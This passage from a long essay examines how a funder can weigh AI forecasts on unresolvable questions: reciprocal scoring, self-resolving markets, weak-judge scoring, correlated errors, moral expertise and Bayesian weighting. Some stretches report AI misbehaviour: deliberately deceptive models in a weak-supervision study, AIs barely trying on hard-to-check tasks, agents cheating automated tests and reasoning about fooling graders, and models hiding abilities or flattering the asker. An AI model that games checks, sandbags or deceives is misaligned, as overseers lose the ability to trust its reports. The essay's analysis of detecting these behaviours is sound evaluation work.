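difference between the average forecasts on the two branches ÷ average spread of forecasts within a branch.

If the forecasters' averages are 13.4% and 1.4%, and individual answers on each branch have a standard deviation of 4 points, the ratio is 3. If the first question were whether the Red Sox will win the World Series, the ratio would be close to zero. The ratio is therefore a good way to discard irrelevant indicators. But a high ratio only means that forecasters agree the indicator matters, and they could all be mistaken.

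AI can help find indicators. In a 2026 experiment at the forecasting company FutureSearch, a developer started with 12 broad questions about AI strategy and had AI models break them down into questions precise enough to forecast. One chain began with whether international cooperation will effectively restrict dangerous uses of AI. It ended with whether the United States and China will set up a joint working group by the end of 2027 to verify compliance with AI safety commitments. The developer selected 36 of the resulting questions, had an AI list ten research topics for each, and took five through to a forecast.

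The developer informally gave the models 9 out of 10 for identifying important questions, 6.5 for finding forecastable indicators, and 6.5 for forecasting from the evidence. The models often chose dates that were too early to be interesting, or tests that AI had already mastered. One model, when forecasting whether a company would confirm that its AI had deliberately hidden its abilities, relied too heavily on a review of about 3,000 transcripts that had found no such case. It gave too little weight to how more capable models might behave.

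These marks were impressions, and the experiment had no outcomes to compare them with. Even with outcomes, one could score only the forecasts about the indicators. The two countries could set up a working group that verifies nothing, or restrict dangerous AI through some other body. An AI that correctly predicted the working group would show that it understands diplomacy between the two governments, but not that it understands what makes restrictions work.

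The funder is in a better position, because it can check the link on similar cases. One indicator for the cancelled programme is whether another laboratory gets the same method to work within two years. Suppose the funder looks back at 80 completed programmes. Of the 40 whose methods later worked elsewhere, 24 had met their goals, compared with 12 of the 40 whose methods did not. The funder can then start from a 60% chance that the cancelled programme would have met its goals if the other laboratory succeeds, and 30% if it fails, instead of relying on the AI's opinion of the link. Cancelled programmes may still differ from completed ones, and for human extinction there are no past cases to check.

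### Agreement among people

Organisers can also score forecasters on how well they predict what other forecasters will say, as *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes. The 2022 report on existential risk recommends a version in which organisers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. If one team says the cancelled programme had a 35% chance of success and the other team's median is 41%, the first team's penalty might be 0.06², or 0.0036. The teams can learn their scores the next day, even for a question about 2100.

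Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* gives a simple explanation of why this should lead teams to the truth. If each team expects the other to try to be accurate, the most accurate answer is the natural one for both to choose. Similarly, two people who have lost each other in a city might both go to the main station because each expects the other to go there.

But the teams can also match each other's forecasts without looking for the right answer. If both always say 50%, they get perfect scores with no effort. Karger and colleagues therefore want rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical. They consider it critical that neither team can know the other's starting assumptions, since a team that knew them could base its forecasts on them instead of studying the question.

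The original study tested the method on questions that did resolve. It randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to a proper scoring rule based on the outcomes. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group. This is good evidence that predicting other people's forecasts can motivate forecasters as well as being scored on outcomes does. Nobody can repeat the test on questions without outcomes. According to the 2022 report, no one yet knows how quickly the accuracy of such forecasts falls over longer horizons.

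Reciprocal scoring also works for counterfactual questions, but their wording needs care. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, give the example of a health measure that governments adopt only when many people are already dying. Mortality may then be higher where the measure is in force, even if it saves lives. The 2022 report avoids this problem with questions about what would happen if a policy took effect immediately and everything else stayed the same. The funder should likewise ask what would have happened if, on the day it cancelled the programme, it had instead continued it with the same staff and the same results so far. A forecaster told only that the programme continued might assume its results had been better.

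Reciprocal scoring typically fails by discouraging people from using knowledge that others lack. Suppose a forecaster has good reason to believe the chance is 30%, but expects the other team to say 10%. If the penalty is the squared difference between the two answers, the forecaster expects a penalty of 0.04 for answering 30% and none for answering 10%. A forecaster who recognizes a misconception that everyone else shares therefore scores best by repeating it.

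The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used this kind of scoring for its most distant questions. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe and a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

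Skill at predicting events, as described earlier, had almost no correlation with estimates of risk, so the link between predicting others' views and giving low estimates may not mean that better judges think the risks are low. People with typical opinions may be able to predict others' views by consulting their own. The link would then mostly reflect which opinions were typical among the participants.

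### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan and colleagues designed a prediction market that addresses some of these problems. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier predictions and add their own. After each prediction, the market closes with a fixed probability, α. When it closes, the last forecaster's prediction takes the place of the outcome.

If the last prediction is *r*, a forecaster who moves the market from *q*₀ to *q* receives

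*r* ln(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀)).

This payment is the amount by which the forecaster reduces the cross-entropy, which measures how badly one set of probabilities matches another. It equals the average improvement in the logarithmic score if the event had probability *r*. Suppose a forecaster raises the market's estimate for the cancelled programme from 40% to 55%. If the last prediction is 60%, the forecaster receives 0.6 × 0.318 − 0.4 × 0.288, or about 0.08. If the last prediction is back at 40%, the forecaster loses about 0.05.

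A forecaster near the end could manipulate this payment. Two forecasters who agree on 90% have a cross-entropy of 0.33, compared with 0.69 if they agree on 50%, so a forecaster can earn more by exaggerating if the last forecaster is swayed. The market therefore pays a flat fee to the last *k* forecasters and uses the formula only for those before them. At least *k* people then add evidence after any prediction that the formula rewards, so the effect of an exaggeration has mostly worn off by the last forecast.

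The random closing rule keeps forecasters from knowing whether they are near the end. If the organiser wants about 40 predictions to count and *k* is 10, setting α to 1/50 gives an average of 50 forecasters. Each has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of receiving the flat fee.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that with a large enough *k*, each forecaster does best by being honest if they believe everyone else is honest. If they all repeat the same number, nobody improves on the previous prediction and the formula gives them no reward. The proof needs five assumptions, some of which are doubtful for a question like the funder's.

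| Assumption | How it could fail for the cancelled programme |
|---|---|
| Forecasters are perfectly rational, care only about their average payment, and know this about each other | People make mistakes and dislike risk |
| They would all give the same probabilities if they had no private evidence | Some are optimists about the field and others are sceptics |
| Different evidence always leads to a different probability | People who round to the nearest 10% hide small differences |
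| Once the true answer is given, one forecaster's evidence says nothing about another's | They have all read the same progress report |
| Everyone has some useful evidence, and nobody's is close to conclusive | Later forecasters may know nothing new |

The fourth assumption is the most important here. The last forecaster is a good substitute for the outcome only after hearing from many people with separate evidence. If 50 people have read the same misleading report, the market will settle on the report's conclusion and reward those who moved towards it. Most prediction markets need a similar assumption to guarantee honesty, but in those markets a real outcome eventually exposes the mistake. Srinivasan and colleagues report no experiments with their market and call testing it the most important next step. They describe the evidence on related methods as limited and mixed.

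### Agreement among AI models

AI models can take the place of the people in these methods. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, have several models answer a question in writing, and use another, often much weaker, model as a judge. The judge doesn't decide which answer is right. It estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without any help and then after reading another model's answer. The second model's score is

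ln(probability after reading its answer) − ln(probability before).

An answer that triples the probability scores 1.10, and one that halves it scores −0.69. The idea is that an honest, informative answer helps the judge predict what other models will write, while a misleading one does not.

The team used 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, including mathematics, medicine and law, and used the correct answers only to check the results. In one experiment, they trained a model to deceive and then retrained it to give answers with high scores. This restored most of its lost accuracy, although the judge had only 135 million parameters and the model had 8 billion. Asking a judge directly whether answers were good worked worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size, but the new method still worked when they were over 100 times its size. Qiu and colleagues explain that a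 weak judge can't solve the problem itself and has to rely on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and gets a lower score.

The method worked much better in some subjects than in others. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.66 across science and technology subjects, but 0.33 in other subjects and 0.02 in the humanities. For general knowledge it was −0.56. The result for mathematics is probably the least relevant to the funder's question, which has no worked solution that different models could reach independently.

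The score of a single answer was also much less informative than an average over many answers. The correlation between an answer's score and whether the answer was correct was at most 0.19, and with the largest judge it was −0.16. These correlations are too low for the funder to rely on the score of one answer, even allowing for the fact that correlations with a yes/no result tend to be low for any method.

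When at least two of the four models were deceptive, one judge scored the deceptive models higher than the honest ones. A smaller judge still scored the honest models higher when two were deceptive, but gave mixed results when three were. The method also worked with models from different developers, which suggests that it doesn't merely reward similar wording. But all these tests compare honest models with deceptive ones, so they don't show what happens when every model is honest and they all make the same mistake. A shared mistake is the greater danger if the funder asks several leading AIs about its programme.

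### Two AIs and the common cold

In July 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked an AI forecaster from FutureSearch about a new philanthropic project to end respiratory infections. He asked whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The AI took five minutes, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%. Another AI, from Preseen, gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she interpreted the question's ambiguous wording.

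Alexander was encouraged by the agreement but noted that the answers couldn't be checked until 2040. He was less willing to accept the two AIs' answers, 1% and 2.2%, about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. He suspected that the question was too unlike those on which AI forecasters have proved themselves. The treaty answers were closer in percentage points than the answers on colds, although one was more than double the other. He doubted them anyway, and was right not to treat agreement as sufficient reason to accept an answer.

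Two forecasters can agree because both are accurate or because they make the same mistake. Suppose each one's error has a standard deviation of *s*, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*. The variance of the difference between their answers is

2*s*²(1 − *ρ*).

Two forecasters' answers will be close if their errors are small (small *s*), but also if their errors are highly correlated (*ρ* close to 1). They will typically differ by about 3 percentage points if their errors are about 2 points and independent, or if their errors are about 10 points with a correlation of 0.96. The answers to one question aren't enough to distinguish these cases.

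AI forecasters' answers are likely to be highly correlated. According to Astral Codex Ten, an AI forecaster is usually a leading general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, with added tools and instructions. Two companies may use the same model, and even different models are trained on much of the same text. Their searches can lead to the same pages, and a list of 212 sources may contain dozens of articles that repeat one press release. The human forecaster's answer is better evidence than a third AI's would be, but she could have found the same pages.

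The AIs may also share habits. Any experienced forecaster would start with a low probability for an ambitious project with a distant deadline, and 5–10% is a natural figure for "unlikely but possible". Three forecasters could give similar answers with little further thought.

They may even agree on the answer to a slightly different question. One reason FutureSearch's AI gave was that the United States has no routine count of colds, so a fall of more than half would be hard to verify. This lowers the chance that the question would resolve Yes, but a donor wants to know whether people will have fewer colds, even if nobody counts them. Systems built to do well on scored questions could easily share the habit of allowing for measurement problems.

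### Testing whether agreement means anything

The most direct test uses questions that have since resolved. Suppose both AIs gave answers close to 7% on 100 past questions. If those answers were well calibrated, about seven of the events should have happened, with a standard deviation of 2.6 if the questions are independent. If 15 happened, the AIs share a bias that comparing their answers would not reveal. The test is most useful when the past questions resemble the unresolved one, so for the question about colds they should concern ambitious technical projects rather than elections.

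It is better to compare each AI's forecasts with those of a strong human team on the same questions than to simply correlate the AIs' errors. Correlating errors would be misleading, because two excellent forecasters with nothing in common will both be far off when an event they rightly called unlikely happens. If the AIs' forecasts are usually both above or both below the humans', by similar amounts, the AIs probably share something that the humans lack. The outcomes of those questions can show whether it is an insight or an error.

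Other tests work on the unresolvable question itself:

- Ask both AIs without letting them search. If they still say about 7% and 9%, the agreement probably comes from their training, and the long list of sources adds little support.
- Give each AI a different half of the documents. Agreement is more impressive if they reach the same answer from separate evidence, as long as they didn't already agree without any.
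- Remove a document that both relied on, such as the project's own estimate that a product is at least five to seven years away. If both answers change a lot, they rest largely on one source.
- Run the same procedure with models from different developers. If the answer depends on the model, the original agreement may only have reflected a shared one.

None of these tests can detect a mistake shared by all the available evidence. If every published account of the cancelled programme came from people who wanted to justify the cancellation, splitting the documents would produce two sets with the same slant.

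The funder can also give two AIs built on different models the shortened files on completed programmes, described in the previous section, and compare their answers with what happened. If the AIs were much more accurate on the programmes where they agreed closely, their agreement on the cancelled programme deserves some weight. If they agreed just as closely when they were wrong, the second AI's answer adds almost nothing to the first.

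## Questions of ethics and philosophy

If a funder accepts an AI's estimate that a new research programme has a 30% chance of success, it still has to decide whether a chance of saving lives in 20 years is worth more than saving fewer lives now. No observation could settle this, because even someone who could watch every possible future would learn only how many lives each choice saved, not how much weight to give them.

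### What a track record tells a layperson

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a layperson can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their ratings and credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these, but a layperson who can't answer questions in a field seems equally unable to tell whether an expert's past answers were right.

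His solution is that a claim can be impossible for laypeople to check at one time and easy at another. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there can check by looking up. Someone who knows nothing about air conditioning can also see that it works again after a repair. If a person is repeatedly right before others can check, especially when there were thousands of possible answers, a layperson can infer that the person has special knowledge. The layperson then has a reason to believe the expert's other claims in the same field, and to give some trust to people the expert has trained.

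An AI's forecasting record is evidence of this kind, but Goldman's argument only works if anyone can eventually see the answer. That will never happen with the claim that future lives matter as much as present ones. An AI could forecast whether public opinion on the claim will change and be scored on that, but the score would only measure how well it predicts what people will think. In 1750, for example, a supporter of slavery could have correctly predicted that most people would one day condemn it.

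People can sometimes trust a field without visible results because of its links to a field that has them. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen gives the example of particle physics. Few people can judge it for themselves, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that reactors work. Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if laypeople have no test for expertise in it and it has no links to a field with such a test. Morality is one of the most likely examples.

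On a cognitive island, people have to rely on their own judgment in a field to choose an adviser in it. Someone with fairly sound moral views may choose well, but Nguyen expects a member of the Ku Klux Klan to choose an adviser who makes their views worse. People who choose the AI whose moral answers sound most sensible to them run the same risk.

### Calibrating moral intuition

Philosophers often test moral principles against intuitions, which are judgments about particular cases that seem right without further argument. One such intuition is that a doctor shouldn't kill a healthy patient to save five others. When a principle conflicts with an intuition, the philosopher revises one or the other until they fit. This method is called reflective equilibrium. Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, points out that scientists adjust theories and data to each other in the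 same way.

Cummins nevertheless thinks that intuitions are worthless as evidence. Irikefe, in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, sets out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientists can trust an instrument because they can check it against things they already know. When critics asked whether the mountains Galileo saw on the Moon were flaws in his telescope, the proper response was to point it at objects of known size and shape.
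2. Checking intuitions this way requires correct answers that don't come from intuition. Experts' intuitions won't do, because nobody has checked those either.
3. The only other source of answers would be a fully worked-out theory of the subject.
4. Anyone who had that theory could answer the question directly, without using intuition.
5. Philosophers can therefore calibrate intuition only when they don't need it, and otherwise they shouldn't trust it.

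One reply is that this standard would rule out every source of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that if each source needs checking by another, the second needs checking by a third, and so on without end. Irikefe points out that even an eye test relies on the examiner's eyesight. The reply shows that Cummins asks for too much, but it gives no reason to trust any particular intuition or AI.

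A more useful reply is that a partial check can be enough. *Intuition & Calibration* (Weinberg, Crowley and colleagues, 2012) discusses testing an instrument on cases with known answers, then using what is understood about how it works to extend the result to other cases. For example, Galileo's telescope was reliable for looking at towers on Earth, and its lenses bend light from the Moon in the same way. Weinberg and colleagues concluded that philosophers did not yet have a good way to do this for intuitions, but might find one.

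Irikefe argues that people are good at judging everyday matters, such as who knows what or whether an action is cruel, and that they use the same ability to judge a philosopher's example, as long as it describes something that could easily happen. Experiments can then show whether irrelevant details, such as the example's wording, affect people's judgments.

This reply is less convincing in ethics than elsewhere, because the known answers are everyday moral judgments, and anyone who doubts those judgments will not accept them as a starting point. It also helps least with the strangest questions, such as whether a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a small, happy one.

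The funder would need a reason to think that the same process produces an AI's forecasts and its moral answers before using its forecasting record to judge both. Developers can train forecasts on outcomes, but must train moral answers on something else, such as people's ratings, so the record may test a different ability from the one that produces the moral answers. The two abilities may share a good deal of general reasoning, but the funder can't tell how much from the record.

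### Identifying moral experts

Even if some people have excellent moral judgment, others may be unable to tell who they are. The philosopher Sarah McGrath made this argument in 2008, and Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, examines it. Its main steps are:

1. On a contested moral question, many people will reject any answer one gives.
2. Someone who has no more reason to suspect a mistake in those people than in themselves doesn't know that their own answer is right.
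3. Agreement among experts could provide such a reason, as it does for global warming.
4. But there is no uncontroversial independent check on who gets moral questions right, and philosophers who study these questions still disagree.
5. So people don't know the answers to contested moral questions, even if some of them are in fact moral experts.

Sherman replies that one can have reason to suspect a mistake without identifying any experts. McGrath accepts that abolitionists had good reason to think that money from the slave trade had distorted their opponents' judgment. No independent check shows that money distorts moral views, but plenty of evidence shows that it distorts other views. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug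 companies. The companies may also have chosen to study more promising drugs. McGrath responds by asking for a current controversy in which one side clearly depends on bias, bad arguments or false information. Sherman proposes same-sex marriage and equality between men and women.

If Sherman is right, an AI with a good factual record can help with moral disagreements. False claims about race supported slavery in the American South, and an AI that is reliable about facts could expose similar errors in present-day arguments. The AI may also be biased, for instance if one answer would suit its developer's business, so the earlier tests for slanted answers are needed here too.

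One could also check an adviser's moral advice by seeing what happens to people who follow it. If their family quarrels keep ending well, the advice was probably good. This works for everyday problems, where most people agree on what a better outcome looks like. But the philosopher Michael Cholbi argues that whether someone meets the conditions for moral expertise depends on which moral theory one accepts. The funder's question is how to weigh some people's lives against others', and watching how those lives go won't answer it.

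Moral knowledge may still be possible. Williamson (2022) argues in *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge* that if there are moral truths, people know some of them. But the funder still needs to know whether this AI is right about this question.

### Habits that may carry over

A good forecasting record is evidence of some habits that are also useful in ethics, such as proportioning confidence to the evidence and changing one's mind when the evidence changes. The funder can partly test whether the AI applies these habits to moral questions. The funder could point out a real contradiction in the AI's moral view in one conversation, and simply insist that the view is wrong in another. If both change the AI's answer equally, the AI is responding to pressure rather than reasons.

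An AI could pass this test and still have terrible values. Someone who thinks that only their compatriots matter can weigh evidence carefully, admit mistakes and forecast elections very well.

Goldman suggests that a layperson can also learn from a debate between experts. If one expert answers every objection and the other can't, the first probably knows more. He warns that quick, polished replies are a poor guide, because skilled debaters can produce them without knowing more. They are an even poorer guide with AI systems, which can reply fluently to almost anything.

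### Separating facts from values

The funder can get more from the AI's record by dividing its question into parts. Suppose the new programme would develop a cheap water filter. The AI gives it a 30% chance of success, and estimates that a working filter would save 1,000 lives about 20 years from now. Spending the same money on clinics would save 200 lives this year. If *w* is the weight of a life saved in 20 years compared with one saved now, and the funder wants to save as many weighted lives as possible on average, the research is better when

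0.3 × 1,000 × *w* > 200,

which means when *w* is more than two thirds. Counting all lives equally favours the research. Discounting future lives by 3% a year makes *w* about 0.55, which favours the clinics. The decision changes at a discount rate of about 2%. Two AIs with identical forecasting records could use rates of 0% and 3% and recommend opposite decisions, and their records would give no reason to prefer either rate.

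| Premise | Type | Support from the AI's record |
|---|---|---|
| The programme has a 30% chance of success | Factual | Good, if the record includes similar programmes |
| A working filter would save 1,000 lives in 20 years | Factual | Weaker, because few AI forecasts over such a long period have scores |
| The clinics would save 200 lives this year | Factual | Good, if the record includes results from similar clinics |
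| Lives saved in 20 years count as much as lives saved now | Evaluative | None |
| A 30% chance of saving 1,000 lives is as good as saving 300 for certain | Evaluative | None |

Sometimes the facts make the disagreement about values irrelevant. If the research had a 10% chance of success, it would save 100 lives on average, and the clinics would be better even with no discount. If the chance were 80%, the research would be better at any discount rate below about 7%. The funder should therefore work out which values would change its decision before asking an AI which ones are correct.

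A single number can also combine facts and values. A discount rate might reflect less concern for future people, or it might allow for the chance that someone else will invent a better filter first. A 2% chance of that each year would reduce the programme's expected benefit by a third over 20 years, enough to make the two options about equal. That chance is a forecast, so the funder should ask for it separately. The earlier test for sycophancy also applies here. If the funder says it cares mainly about people alive today, the 30% shouldn't change.

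### Using AI for questions that are hard to check

Some people who work on AI and forecasting are more hopeful. Lukas Finnveden, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), suggests using forecasts over one to twelve months to learn which kinds of argument, and which ways of working with an AI, lead people to accurate forecasts. Researchers would then apply those methods to longer-range questions and to questions without outcomes. Finnveden wants lessons that people can understand, such as whether arguments from analogy tend to work, because nobody could judge whether an incomprehensible 100,000-word prompt would keep working on a different kind of question.

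Finnveden also proposes having a team make AI advice as subtly misleading as possible, to see whether the people receiving it notice. If those people end up with terrible forecasts, we should assume that a scheming AI could mislead us about long-range questions too. Starting early to build a track record on important real-world questions would help people judge later how far to trust AI systems.

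In ethics, Finnveden expects AI to help people imagine the realistic consequences of moral principles, predict which ways of deliberating will go wrong, and understand the factual causes of moral disagreement. A forecasting record is relevant to these tasks because they are mostly factual. It is less useful for choosing between values, because an argument that works well for predicting events may be a bad moral argument. For example, giving extra weight to the status quo often improves forecasts, but the fact that an arrangement is likely to last is no evidence that it is fair.

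Ozzie Gooen, who runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, argues that AI systems can become good at high-level strategy even though it is harder to verify than mathematics. AI has been improving at parts of software engineering that are also hard to verify. Gooen accepts that strategic judgment is difficult to test, but considers prediction markets a fairly good test. He also thinks people should be about as suspicious of human intellectuals as of AI systems, since most human intellectuals would refuse to be tested.

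Comparing an AI with people is fair, since the funder's alternative is usually a human adviser with no scored record. The comparison works better for strategy than for values, though, because someone can eventually observe a strategy's consequences. An AI's moral mistakes could also spread further than a person's. A philosopher with a mistaken view of future generations may influence a few thousand readers, while a widely used AI could give the same bad advice to every funder that asks.

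Taking moral answers on trust may also be a problem, however reliable the source. Nguyen notes that we readily accept a mechanic's word that a car needs a new belt, but that it seems odd to believe euthanasia is wrong only because someone said so. The funder can avoid this problem by asking the AI for the best arguments for and against discounting future lives, then choosing its own discount rate.

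## Deciding how much weight to give the answer

The funder can choose its own values, but it must decide how far the AI's factual answers should change its mind. It can calculate this with Bayes' rule. It will have to guess some of the inputs, but it can use the calculation to see which guesses make a difference to the result.

### From a yes to a probability

Suppose the funder has defined success and, before asking the AI, thinks there is a 30% chance that the cancelled research programme would have succeeded. The funder then asks the AI for a yes or no answer, and the AI says yes. On the scored questions in its record, the AI said yes to 80% of the claims that turned out to be true and 20% of those that turned out to be false.

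If this skill transfers to the cancelled programme, the AI has an 80% chance of saying yes if the programme would have succeeded and a 20% chance if it would have failed. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 4, and by Bayes' rule the funder multiplies its odds of success by this ratio. The funder's earlier estimate of a 30% chance means odds of 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 0.43. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 1.71, which is a probability of 1.71 ÷ 2.71, or 63%.

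Now suppose there is only a 40% chance that the skill transfers, and that otherwise the AI's answer is a coin toss. The chance of a yes is then

- 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62 if the programme would have succeeded, and
- 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.38 if it would have failed.

The likelihood ratio falls to 0.62 ÷ 0.38, or about 1.63. The odds rise from 0.43 to only 0.70, which is a probability of 41%. The table shows how the result depends on the chance of transfer.

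| Chance of transfer | Likelihood ratio of a yes | Probability after a yes | Probability after a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 30% | 30% |
| 20% | 1.27 | 35% | 25% |
| 40% | 1.63 | 41% | 21% |
| 60% | 2.13 | 48% | 17% |
| 80% | 2.85 | 55% | 13% |
| 100% | 4.00 | 63% | 10% |

The AI might also say yes whatever the truth is, perhaps because it can tell that the funder hopes to pay for a similar programme. If the funder gives this a 10% chance and reduces the coin-toss share from 60% to 50%, the chance of the AI saying yes becomes 0.67 if the true answer is yes and 0.43 if it is no. The ratio is 1.56, which gives a 40% probability that the true answer is yes. The change is small because a coin toss would have produced a yes half the time. If the whole 60% went to an AI that always says yes, the probability would be 37%.

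*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) examines a similar model, in which a source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random. In such models, an answer also changes how much one should trust the source. With a 30% prior, a skilled AI would say yes only 38% of the time (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), while a coin toss would give yes 50% of the time. A yes is therefore slight evidence against skill, and lowers the chance of transfer from 40% to 34%. The 41% already includes this effect, but the funder should start from 34% when it asks its next question.

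An answer of no would have raised the chance of transfer to 45%. So the AI gains trust by agreeing with what the funder already believed, even though no outcome has confirmed the answer. Merdes and colleagues argue that the models they tested don't show how to establish a source's reliability from its reports alone, so the funder needs other evidence of the AI's reliability.

The funder also has to avoid counting evidence twice. If its 30% prior came from the same progress reports that the AI read, the AI's "yes" adds less than the calculation implies. The funder can reduce this problem by setting its prior before anyone opens the file, based only on how often such programmes succeed.

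### When the AI gives a very small probability

If the AI states a probability, the funder can take a weighted average of the AI's figure and its own. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply this idea to scientific reports on unlikely disasters. A report's estimate holds only if its argument is sound, so

P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(unsound) × P(disaster if unsound).

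In their example, a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Assuming that only one argument in a thousand is flawed may be optimistic. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals.

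An AI's estimate of extinction risk needs the same treatment. Suppose the estimate is 0.01%, and someone who would otherwise say 2% is 90% sure that the AI's forecasting skill transfers to this question. The weighted average is 0.21%, about 20 times the AI's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% chance that the skill doesn't transfer. The AI's record can therefore do little to support a very low estimate unless transfer is almost certain. Ord and colleagues point out that a second, independent argument reduces the remaining doubt, but a second argument from the same AI may not be independent.

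### Setting the chance of transfer

The funder can get the 40% by multiplying the probabilities of the three premises in the first section: that the record shows real skill, that the new question calls for the same skill, and that the AI uses that skill when its answer won't be scored. If these probabilities are 90%, 55% and 80%, each assuming the earlier premises hold, the product is about 40%.

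The 90% has the best support because the funder can check that the AI made its forecasts before the events and did well against a strong rival on the same questions.

How much the funder should trust the 55% depends on how closely the scored questions resemble the one about the cancelled programme. The calculation relies on the AI's ability to tell true claims from false ones, which barely carried over in the biology experiments. Igoe and colleagues also found that models changed their probabilities in response to evidence by more than the outcomes justified, so the funder should measure the AI's rates of 80% and 20% from outcomes instead of asking the AI how strong its evidence is. Tests on shortened files from completed programmes would provide closer evidence than the general record, and so would forecasts about current grants. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has its grantmakers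 predict the results of grants to test their judgment, and an AI could answer the same questions.

The 80% should reflect the tests for reward-seeking and reduced effort. Ryan Greenblatt reports in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that AIs seem to barely try on tasks that are very hard to check, such as conceptual writing. This is one researcher's impression of models from early 2026, but those tasks are the most like the funder's question. MIRI, an institute that studies AI risk, reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that agents often cheat on automated tests and reason explicitly about fooling the grader. If the AI's answer changes with who seems to be asking, 80% is too high.

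The figure of 55% doesn't come from an experiment, and two people could reasonably choose 30% and 70%. Meester (2019), in *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court*, objects to putting numbers on such judgments and argues that a Bayesian analysis of a whole court case isn't feasible. This is a good reason not to treat 41% as a measurement. But the funder still has to decide, and refusing to choose a number only hides the weight it gives the AI. The funder can use a range instead. If the chance of transfer is between 20% and 60%, the programme's chance of success is between 35% and 48%, and often the best decision is the same throughout that range.

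### Many answers that share one error

An AI that has misunderstood the research field will probably misunderstand it in every conversation. In the calculation, it tosses the coin once for the question and repeats the result each time it is asked. If the funder asked ten times, got ten yeses and counted each as separate evidence, it would multiply its odds by 1.63 ten times and reach 98%, which is too high.

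The number of independent answers that *N* answers are worth is roughly

*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of AI in competition mathematics, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which are worth 2.6. Telling the AI to use a different strategy on each attempt seems an obvious remedy, but the paper concludes that it doesn't work.

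The correlation can be much higher than 0.3. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions requiring a rough estimate of a quantity. For a typical model, about 91% of the variation in error came from a mistake that all its answers to a question shared. Thirty answers were worth only 1.1 independent ones, and averaging them reduced the error by 1.7%. Without the shared mistake, averaging would have reduced it by at least 74%. At a correlation of 0.91, ten yeses would raise the funder's probability to about 42% instead of 98%.

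Discussion didn't help much either. When copies of a model debated for three rounds, their disagreement fell by 93% but their shared error stayed the same. A funder watching such a debate might mistake the growing agreement for progress towards the truth. These were small models, so the figures may differ for leading ones.

Asking different models is better, but it adds less evidence than the number of answers suggests. In the same study, thirty answers from different models were worth about 1.7 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges was worth 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.5 independent ones.

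It's less clear how to choose models that make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer or were more accurate. Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear difference between models of the same family and others. If nine AIs all answer yes but count as 2.2 independent answers, the funder's estimate rises to about 55%. It should rise by less if all nine lack the same skill.

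Long reports can hide this problem. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that a conclusion drawn from many pieces of AI research can be badly wrong even if every piece is correct, because whoever combines them may overlook their shared assumptions. These assumptions are harder to spot when there is more research to combine.

### Stakes and reversibility

A probability of 41% can justify one decision and not another. If an action gains *G* when the claim is true and loses *L* when it is false, it is worth taking on average when the probability is above

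*L* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

Suppose the new programme will work if the cancelled one would have, and fail otherwise. The table compares four decisions.

| Decision | Gain if it would work | Loss if it would not | Probability needed | At 30% | At 41% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the programme, large benefit | $2 million | $1 million | 33% | No | Yes |
| Fund the programme, smaller benefit | $1 million | $1 million | 50% | No | No |
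| Pay for a pilot, then continue only if it works | $1 million | $200,000 | 17% | Yes | Yes |
| Keep the old programme's irreplaceable samples | $990,000 | $10,000 | 1% | Yes | Yes |

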